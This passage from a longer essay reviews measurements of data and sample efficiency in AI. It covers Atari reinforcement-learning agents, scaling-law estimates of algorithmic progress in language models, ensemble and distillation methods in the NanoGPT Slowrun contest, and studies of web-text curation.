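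The trend may also partly reflect researchers beginning to aim at sample efficiency itself. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined six improvements to DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient in the low-data range when researchers adjusted its settings in 2019 and 2020, mainly by having it update more often. A large saving had therefore been available since 2017 without any new idea. Dorner expects such adjustments to have diminishing returns. He also argues that if early researchers had wasted many samples because they cared little about sample efficiency, their results should lie well above his fitted curves, and they don't. This is weak evidence, because a curve fitted to inflated early results would run close to them anyway.

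A stronger defence is that most of the algorithms in Dorner's main Atari series were judged on their final score after 200 million frames or more, so researchers had little reason to save samples. The worry applies more to control from pictures, where Dorner thinks it may partly explain the fast rate, and to Atari 100k, which was designed to reward sample efficiency.

Dorner raises several other objections to his own study. Published curves leave out the samples that researchers use during development. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed less than a third of the original training when OpenAI reran it with the finished design. One could also argue that the real progress lies in solving tasks that no earlier agent could solve, and that a fixed threshold doesn't measure this progress. He answers that training on already solved tasks, such as driving, would have great economic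 value if it worked outside simulators.

Much of the reduction in samples also came from using more computation on each one. Dorner knew this, and cites a version of Rainbow that used 32 times as much computation per sample, but thought the increase was usually far smaller. Later work relies on extra computation more openly. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 with five pooled networks, which needed eight times BBF's computing time. But BBF matched EfficientZero with less than a quarter of the GPU time, so agents have also become better at using computation to save samples. Because computation gets cheaper every year, using more of it to save samples is often worthwhile, but this means that part of the trend in sample efficiency comes from Moore's law itself.

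The most important objection for the cost of data is that simulated samples take almost no human work, so halving the number needed saves almost no labour. Dorner cites a system that generated a billion frames for $25, and at that price DQN's 200 million frames would cost $5. People have to write the simulator and decide what to reward, but that work is the same whether the agent then takes a million steps or a billion.

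Dorner does not dispute this. He studied simulations because sample efficiency should matter in the physical world, where robots are slow and break, and a person may have to reset the scene after each attempt. But he could not measure progress there. Only 31 papers had cited the most popular set of robot benchmarks, and only one of those papers reported a result on it. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) draws the same contrast, attributing superhuman results in Go and competitive programming to the low cost of interaction, and the lack of such results in robotics to its high cost. If efficiency in robotics improved as fast as in Dorner's simulations, it could save many human hours, but his data cannot show that it does.

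### Whether the rate held after 2021

Atari 100k fixes the number of samples and lets the score vary, so its records can't be converted directly into a halving time. A few later results do compare agents at the same performance, and they allow rough estimates from pairs of dates:

| Performance level | Agents compared | Reduction in samples | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's final score, 26 games | DQN (2015), EfficientZero (2021) | about 500-fold | 9 months |
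| DQN's score, 55 games | DQN (2015), BBF (2023) | 128- to 500-fold | 11 to 14 months |
| Rainbow's score after 20 million steps, 55 games | Rainbow (2017), BBF (2023) | 20-fold | about 15 months |

The second row gives a range because Schwarzer and colleagues compared BBF with DQN twice, once after DQN had played for 256 hours and once after it had trained 500 times as much as BBF. All three rows are close to Dorner's 10 to 18 months, even though none of the newer agents existed when he collected his data.

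However, these averages over six to eight years obscure a slowdown at the end. EfficientZero reached human level with two hours of play in 2021, and BBF needed the same two hours in 2023. BBF was still a big step among agents that don't learn a model of the game, reaching human level with a fifth of the samples that SR-SPR needed. But between 2021 and 2023, the best agents of any kind reduced only the computation needed to reach human level, not the amount of play.

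If the number of samples needed had kept halving every 11 months after November 2021, an agent in December 2026 could match EfficientZero after about 2,100 steps, or less than two and a half minutes of play. Agents in 2026 still train for the full 100,000 steps, and the record median has risen only from 1.09 to 1.29. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games, and its 2024 successor beat the tester in 15. In Private Eye, the successor scored 100 points and the tester scored 69,571.

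Progress has also been slow on other games that require a lot of exploration, or in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) covers ten such games, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge (the latter is not among the 26). Its agent still trained on 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN used in 2015.

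Part of the slowdown may be due to researchers losing interest. Schwarzer and colleagues described Atari 100k as apparently saturated in 2023 and noted that researchers were moving to more realistic tests. But the halving time also cannot stay constant forever, because an agent needs at least one sample to learn a task. Dorner calculated that his curve for Walker Walk, in which a simulated figure learns to walk from pictures, would reach a single sample within six and a half years, or around 2027. In 2024, Wang and colleagues still gave their agents 100,000 steps to learn it.

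## Language models: learning more from the same text

Unlike agents in simulated games, language models learn from text that people wrote, and the supply grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows about 3 percent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. Some researchers have measured the data efficiency of language models by comparing hundreds of published models from different years, and others by keeping the text fixed and testing how much more a model can learn from it.

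### The scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent, and a lower loss is better.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It is now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with its help:

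L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

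DeepMind published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With this β, doubling the text reduces the last term by only 18 percent, and halving that term takes 12 times as much text.

### Adding the calendar year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the formula to estimate how fast training methods improve. They assumed that a better method has the same effect as having more text and more parameters, and that both effects grow exponentially. For text, this gives the effective data:

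D_eff = D · exp[(β_year/β_data)(Y − Y₀)]

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. β_data is the exponent β from the scaling law, and β_year is the rate at which the data term shrinks each year when the amount of text stays the same. Putting D_eff in place of D turns the data term into

(B/D^β_data) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)).

Effective data has doubled when the exponent in the first of these formulas reaches ln 2, so the doubling time is

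T_D = ln 2 · β_data/β_year.

The rate depends on both constants. If β_data is small, extra text lowers the loss only a little, so it would take much more text to match even a slight yearly fall in the loss.

Ho and colleagues treated parameters in the same way. Training takes roughly 6 · N · D operations, so the growth rate of effective computation is the sum of the rates for parameters and text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the score on at least one of three standard test collections. Two of these collections come from Wikipedia, and the third is Penn Treebank. They took most of the scores from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Their main fit used at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many models would not dominate.

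Effective computation doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues revised this to 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, in the version they presented at a conference later that year.

The paper gives no headline figure for data alone, but one follows from its central estimates. In the first version, β_data is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, so effective data doubles every 0.77 years, or about nine months. The revised constants give a doubling time of six to seven months. In both versions, nearly all the progress is in the data term rather than the parameter term.

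However, this split is not reliable. In the first version, the 95 percent interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080, which includes zero, or no progress. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, the samples that showed faster progress in using text showed slower progress in using parameters. The combined rate was positive in about 95 percent of the resamples, but the data weren't enough to determine how to divide it between text and parameters. The formula also counts a model trained on better-chosen text as one that uses its text more efficiently.

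The fit also can't show that progress was steady, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues tried letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. With 2017 as the cutoff, progress looked much faster afterward than before, but the other years they tried made little difference, and they describe the test as statistically weak. Formulas whose exponents changed over time predicted the scores about as well as the preferred formula.

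Some of the progress came in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, was worth nearly two years of average progress. At the average rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their collection shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

### Developers who differ in the same year

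Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another weakness. The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good at using text, but some have better methods than others, and this may affect how much text they choose to use. Let ε be how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. If we ignore E and the parameter term and take logarithms, the loss is

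ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε.

Ho and colleagues knew D and Y for each model but not ε. If the developers with the best methods also have the most text, their models have low losses for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to the text. It then overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress, β_year/β. But a developer with better methods may collect less text because it needs less to beat its competitors, in which case the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress.

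Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, which nobody has measured.

Some evidence suggests that the error makes progress look faster than it is. Experiments that train the same kind of model on different amounts of text avoid this bias, because the methods cannot vary with the amount of text. Whitfill cites a value of about 0.37 for β from such experiments, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. A β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast, so this correction would lengthen the nine-month doubling time above to about seven years.

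Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues think the exponents disagree because shallow and steep curves look much alike over the range of model sizes in their collection. Their preferred formula also leaves out E, which could have lowered the exponent. That would be harmless, since β_year would fall by about the same factor and the ratio would hold, but the exponents hardly changed when they put E back in. The published models are therefore compatible with a doubling time for data of less than a year or of several years.

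### How far a larger model can replace text

A developer can also save text without any better method, by training a larger model. The scaling law puts a limit on this.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of computation, which is proportional to N · D, and divides it between parameters and text so as to get the lowest loss. At the best division, making the model 1 percent larger and the text 1 percent smaller leaves the loss unchanged. This requires

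α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The model term is then β/α times as large as the data term, and the two together add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. If the model now grows without limit, its term disappears, and the data term can rise to that total without any increase in the loss. The smaller amount of text D′ that is now enough satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published constants, this is about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original text.

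In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues recovered the data points from one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. They got about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β, the value that Whitfill uses. This reduces the limit to about 7. It also means that text is more useful than the published constants suggested, since halving the data term takes 6.5 times as much text instead of 12. The same equations give the saving for a model of any size:

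| Parameters multiplied by | Text needed divided by (published constants) | Text needed divided by (refit) | Computation multiplied by (published constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 6.2 | about 140 |
| no limit | 8.5 | 7.0 | no limit |

The first tenfold increase in model size takes little computation and saves the most text. The third takes eight times as much computation as the second and saves little more text. Cheaper chips therefore can't sustain exponential gains in data efficiency by making larger models affordable. Developers who want to save more text have to change how the model learns from it.

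### More passes, and averaged models

Kim and colleagues looked for such changes. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, but set no limit on computation. Their baseline was the usual approach when text is scarce, which is to make the model larger and train it on several passes, or epochs, through the text.

Both measures helped at first but eventually hurt performance. After too many epochs the models began to overfit: they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The scaling law above has no term for overfitting, so with ordinary training on repeated text, a larger model may make up for a smaller shortage of text than the table suggests.

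The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so patterns that recur in the text survive better than details of a single passage. Developers usually set the strength of the decay at 0.1, a value carried over from older models. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With that setting, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best baseline.

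The second was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text from different random starting parameters, whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues use earlier theoretical work to explain why this helps. Often several clues in a passage would each be enough to predict the next word, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

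Large ensembles performed best when their members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model, so each member overfitted more. This probably does less harm in an ensemble because the members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

To express these gains as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues trained the baseline on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to its losses. They could then read off how much text the baseline would need to match each improved method:

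| Method | Loss | Data efficiency at the estimated limit | Data efficiency of the best trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The estimated limits assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The right-hand column is more reliable because it describes models that exist. Its last entry is an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

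The improvement was similar at all four amounts of text, and the fitted curves had nearly the same exponents. If that continues, the new methods multiply the value of every token by a constant, which is when a single halving time makes sense. But each curve was fitted to only four points, and for the improved methods those points are themselves extrapolations.

An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this computation with distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. They had the ensemble generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's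 improvement.

More surprisingly, distillation also worked when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student, although the generated text contained no new facts. The student did better than its teacher and matched the 3.43 limit. One theory is that the student, which starts from its own random parameters, combines what it would have learned alone with what the teacher learned, much as an ensemble would. The training mixture has to include real text, because other researchers have found that models trained on generated text can get worse.

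Saving text matters more for specialised subjects, where there is less of it. Kim and colleagues further trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on the whole collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the comparison favours the ensemble, because part of the gain came from better training settings, which the model with 73 billion tokens didn't get. With 4 billion tokens, updating the model after smaller batches of text was alone enough to raise the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

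### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to learn the most from a fixed amount of text. Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest loss on text held back for testing wins. The name refers to older "speedrun" contests, in which the text is unlimited and the fastest training wins. Some tracks cap the training time, but the main one allows up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week.

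The contest began on 26 February 2026 with a single model of 2.7 billion parameters that already used the strong weight decay from Kim and colleagues' work. Training it took 47 minutes on eight chips and cost about $12. These are the main records on the unlimited track, followed by a later result from Q Labs:

| Date in 2026 | Loss | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | One model with strong weight decay |
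| 27 February | 3.264 | Ensemble of eight models |
| 4 March | 3.185 | Changes to the network's design |
| 7 March | 3.126 | Each new model also learns from the one before |
| 13 March | 3.089 | Ten models, with some layers used repeatedly |
| 19 March | 3.045 | Larger models and more repetition of layers |
| 31 March | 3.024 | Twenty models, with a different way of averaging |
| 23 April | 3.001 | More models, and changes to design and training |
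| June | 2.987 | 480 snapshots from five training runs |

In terms of probability, the typical chance that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 3.3 to 5.0 percent.

Several of these changes use more computation on each token. One is to pass text through some of the network's middle layers several times instead of the usual once, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. For the April record, models were also trained to predict later tokens as well as the next one, which gave them more to learn from in each passage, much as predicting the next screen did for EfficientZero.

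The June result comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to build an ensemble with less compute than training every member from scratch. The researchers saved many versions of a model during a single run. The learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, starts high and falls over two epochs. As it falls, the model settles into a good solution, and the researchers save a snapshot. They then raise the learning rate again, which pushes the model away from that solution and towards a different one. Weight decay is weak when the learning rate is high and gets stronger as it falls.

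After some initial cycles, each snapshot also serves as a teacher for the next. In ordinary training, the model's only target is the token that came next. The previous snapshot also supplies probabilities for all the other tokens, which show, for example, that "sofa" would have been a much better guess than "Tuesday" where the text has "couch". Without this step, the loss of a 256-epoch ensemble rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

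Finally, Mandal and colleagues used a small amount of extra text to decide how much weight to give each snapshot. The procedure often favoured snapshots that were mediocre individually but made up for the errors of others. When they limited it to eight snapshots, it chose only two of the eight with the lowest losses.

With these three techniques, they needed only about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256. They then ran the method for 960 epochs, reached a loss of 2.987, and estimated that the standard baseline would need 12.9 times as much text to do as well. The factor was 16 when measured by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, and it ranged from 13 to 20 on the individual tests, so a single figure for data efficiency is approximate even for one system.

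Using less data required more processing. Over the 960 epochs, the models processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match what the baseline would achieve with about 1.3 billion. The 12.9-fold gain can exceed the limit of 8.5 derived above because that limit applies to enlarging one model without changing how it learns.

### A trend or quick first gains

The 12.9-fold improvement within four months probably does not reflect a yearly rate, because 86 percent of the fall in loss between February and June came in the first three weeks.

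The loss exaggerates this slowdown somewhat, because each further reduction is harder to get and worth more text, so estimates of data efficiency are a better guide. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens had matched a standard model trained on a billion, a tenfold gain. Mandal and colleagues calculate that a loss of about 3.00, which the contest reached on 23 April, corresponds to a factor of about 12. The factor therefore rose from 10 to 12 in five weeks, a rate that would double it every four or five months, and then to 12.9 by June, a rate that would double it every one to two years.

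The early gains were also unusually easy. Ensembles, weight decay and distillation are old techniques. The contest's largest single improvement came on its second day, when Q Labs averaged eight models instead of using one. Kim and colleagues note that their methods resemble ones researchers used when datasets were small. Developers of language models had little reason to use such methods while new text was plentiful. The Atari agent Rainbow had improved just as quickly once researchers tuned it to save samples.

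Much of the progress on the unlimited track came from more computation. The first record took 47 minutes on one machine with eight chips, and the April record took 68 hours on four such machines, about 350 times as much machine time. A track limited to one hour shows roughly what better methods achieved without this increase. The loss on that track fell from 3.402 to 3.195 by 26 April, about half as far as on the unlimited track. Even this progress was fastest at the start, with half of it coming in the first six days.

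A slower trend could still continue after the easy gains. Both tracks were still producing records in late April, and few researchers had worked on the problem before. But estimating a rate for later years would require records over a longer period, with computation held constant or at least reported alongside the loss.

It would also need evidence from larger models. These experiments used between 100 million and 1.6 billion tokens for pretraining, while developers of leading models use trillions. Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning techniques work at a larger scale. Cost is one obstacle, because a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one pass through its training text cannot easily pay for hundreds more passes. The techniques are more likely to be affordable for small collections, such as text in a rare language or a specialised field, where people would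 otherwise have to write more.

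## Better selection of web text

Developers of the largest models have mostly relied on choosing better pages from the web, which takes less compute than training on the same text hundreds of times. This is usually called curation, and it includes extracting the text from web pages, removing duplicates, filtering out poor material and deciding how much of each source to include.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

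In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment designed to separate the effect of better text from that of better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (a network design and its training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which Wang, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) and which has about a trillion tokens of English. The researchers trained every recipe on every corpus, 49 combinations in all.

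The researchers couldn't compare these models by their loss, because each corpus has its own held-out text and some text is easier to predict. Instead they used OLMES, a standard set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

To turn test scores into savings, they trained models with five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several ways of dividing the computation between a larger model and more text, and kept the best one. The resulting scores form a curve that rises with the budget. To compare two corpora, they picked a score s on the older corpus's curve and found the smallest budget at which the newer corpus reached it:

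compute multiplier = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

If the old corpus needs 10^19 operations for a certain score and the new one needs 10^18, the multiplier is 10. The same procedure works for recipes. These are the gains between 2019 and 2025 at the largest budget:

| What changed | Total gain | Gain per year | Computation needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 39 months |
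| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 18 months |

On these figures, better text saved about three times as much computation as better recipes. The researchers also concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because a simple sum fitted the 49 scores well:

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus

This accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. However, if the savings were independent, they should roughly multiply to 44 (12.0 times 3.7), which is three times the gain from changing both. The savings therefore seem to overlap more than the fit suggests. Each of the 49 scores comes from a single training run, so the remaining 12 percent could be noise or real interaction.

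The models were tiny, and the largest runs used about 10^19 operations. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *DataComp-LM* that a run of 2 × 10^19 operations takes 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so the largest runs here would have taken about 13 hours. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) cite estimates in *Will we run out of data?* of around 5 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, five million times as many as in those runs.

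At this small scale, even the oldest corpus, OpenWebText, was probably big enough, so the gain reflects better pages rather than more of them. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. Above roughly 2.4 × 10^19 operations, a model would start to run out of OpenWebText, and the newer corpora would also benefit from being larger.

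This may explain why The Pile unexpectedly did much worse than its predecessor, OpenWebText. The Pile has 22 sources, including patents, court opinions, computer code and parliamentary debates. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and the runs were too short for The Pile's greater size to matter. The researchers had to extrapolate to get the multipliers for The Pile and for GPT-NeoX, a recipe that scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget. Choosing a different corpus or recipe to represent a year could change the rates considerably.

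The researchers doubt that the result carries over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad pages, while a large one may be able to learn from the good pages despite the bad ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to go through it many times. Many of the advances in training recipes since 2019 keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory but don't reduce the number of operations, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

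### How a filter chooses pages

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Li and colleagues built a test bed of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. In 416 experiments, they kept the training recipe fixed and changed only how the data was curated. Their main measure is the average score on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

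The first step was to separate each page's text from its menus and formatting code. Using a better program for this, instead of Common Crawl's own extracted text, raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1. Simple rules then removed spam, and another program removed near-duplicates.

The largest improvement came from a classifier, a small program that learns to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues used fastText, which represents each word or short sequence of words as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the whole page to get a single list v and calculates

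p = σ(w · v + b),

where σ is the same function as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula and p is the estimated probability that the page belongs with the good examples. Training adjusts the lists, the weights w and the constant b on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. The program then scores the whole corpus, and the developer keeps the best tenth.

The choice of good examples mattered a lot. When the examples were Wikipedia articles, a model trained on the filtered text scored 35.7. The score rose to 41.0 when the examples were instructions with answers, mostly written by models, mixed with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Keeping the best 20 percent of pages instead of the best 10 percent lowered this to 38.7. A filter that ranked pages by how many others link to them did worse than no filter.

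*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues did not have to label the 400,000 documents individually, because they treated each existing collection as entirely good or entirely bad. The average document in their pool has about 1,200 tokens, or some 960 words, so reading 400,000 of them at 240 words a minute would take about 27,000 hours, slightly more than the highest estimate above for labelling ImageNet's competition pictures. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in selecting text that trains a good model.

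*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* found that some pages the filter gave a zero percent chance of being good were well-written and informative. They include many news articles, probably because the filter's good examples were mostly questions and answers, so it learned to recognise the format as well as the quality.

Wang and colleagues tried to choose examples for training their filter with less guesswork. They gave a model that had nearly finished training a last portion of text, 30 percent of which came from the candidate examples. If the model's test scores rose more than usual, they used those examples to train the filter. One trial takes about 110 hours of chip time, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The finished filter, trained on 600,000 examples, can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors.

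People still write the rules, suggest the candidate examples and run the trials. But this work hardly grows with the number of pages, so the human time per page is close to zero.

It is less clear that curation improves at a steady rate. Li and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The models scored 34.2 with C4, a corpus from around 2020, 36.9 with RefinedWeb, from 2023, and 44.1 with the classifier-filtered corpus that Li and colleagues built a year later. Most of the gain over four years therefore came in a single step, and the average of 1.51 a year may also be largely due to one jump.

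### Less computation, not less human work

A twelvefold saving in computation reduces the text needed for training by a factor of only about 3.5. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, and the optimal numbers of both grow at roughly the same rate, so each shrinks by a factor of √12. The number of training tokens needed would then halve about every 40 months, while the computation halves about every 20.

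Even this counts only the text that survives the filter. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or one in 63. Ultra-FineWeb keeps about one in 15 tokens from a corpus that other researchers had already cleaned. A developer may therefore train on fewer tokens than before but have to collect more pages to get them.

The saving in human hours is smaller still, because developers paid for few hours to begin with. They paid neither the people who wrote the web pages nor the Reddit users whose votes on links selected the pages in 2019. Replacing those votes with a classifier let developers search far more of the web, and models trained on the resulting text need less chip time, but paid human effort per capability has barely changed.

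### Data or a few design changes

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better text and better methods in their estimate. Anson Ho returned to the question in a 2026 review of software progress for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability now falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the designs of the two models aren't very different.

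Ho thinks that data accounts for much of the gap. He says the best argument for this comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often model-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs whose benefits appear only with more computation.

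Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without each major innovation to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, as in the grid of recipes and corpora. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold one.

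Unlike the others, two changes bring a larger benefit as the amount of computation grows. One is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 352. The other change is the correction that came with the Chinchilla scaling law. Developers who followed an earlier law made their models too large and trained them on too little text, a mistake that does more harm as the amount of computation grows. Correcting it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining changes together contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.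 On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of this total.

Measured efficiency can rise just because training budgets grow, which matters for any claim of steady exponential progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, someone measuring efficiency against the LSTM would find a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even if nobody had invented anything after 2018. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement would appear to gain 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

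The factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a lot. Ho's review quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which efficiency grew 2.23-fold a year, but the revised figure is about 2.1.

Gundlach and colleagues also provide little evidence about data, because they ran no experiments with different corpora. They estimated from other people's results that better data contributed at most a factor of three, but left it out of their total because the estimate was so uncertain. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from data, other innovations or errors in either estimate.

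Byrnes examined a case in which both data and methods had changed. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on the same 22 tests that Li and colleagues used. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better text. He chose these factors to fit the total rather than measuring them, but the grid experiment later gave a similar split, with 12.0 for text and 3.7 for recipes.

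Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. One listed about 15 innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that may give a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes had estimated that learning methods, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, had brought a three- to fivefold gain since 2018. He raised that estimate to as much as tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023, and one of its researchers replied that many of these innovations came later.

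The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, which matched two model families from 2023 on one test using about a tenth of their computation. The reader took this as a sign that DeepMind had made large improvements in method that it had not described. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text included 20 times as many books as the others'. The published facts fit either explanation, since nobody trained a model with Gopher's method on the other models' text.

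Others who replied questioned whether the division between data and algorithms makes sense at all. A classifier is an algorithm, so a corpus filtered by a classifier could count as algorithmic progress, as could text generated by a model. The grid experiment avoids this problem by counting everything that happens before training as data, but a different convention would split the same results differently.

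| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of recipes and corpora | Public corpora, 2019–2025 | 1.51 | Tests |
| Grid of recipes and corpora | Public recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.24 | Tests |
| Byrnes | Learning methods since 2018, without the transformer or the Chinchilla correction | up to about 1.3 | Judgement |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Design and training methods, 2012–2023 | about 2.1 | Loss, extrapolated |
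| Ho and colleagues | Methods and text together, to 2023 | about 3 | Loss |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | about 10 | Judgement |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate covers. The grid begins in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, and its compute budgets are too small for the Chinchilla correction to matter much. It also leaves out post-training and the data that developers pay for or keep private. Its joint rate of 1.57 a year is therefore compatible with faster progress at the leading companies, but it doesn't directly support a figure as high as 10.

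### Why loss and test scores disagree

A model's loss on a fixed text depends on how well it predicts everything in that text, including names, advertisements and small talk. Filtering removes much of this material from the training data. A model trained on the filtered data may answer more exam questions correctly but predict an ordinary web page no better, or even worse. Studies based on loss therefore tend to understate the value of curation.

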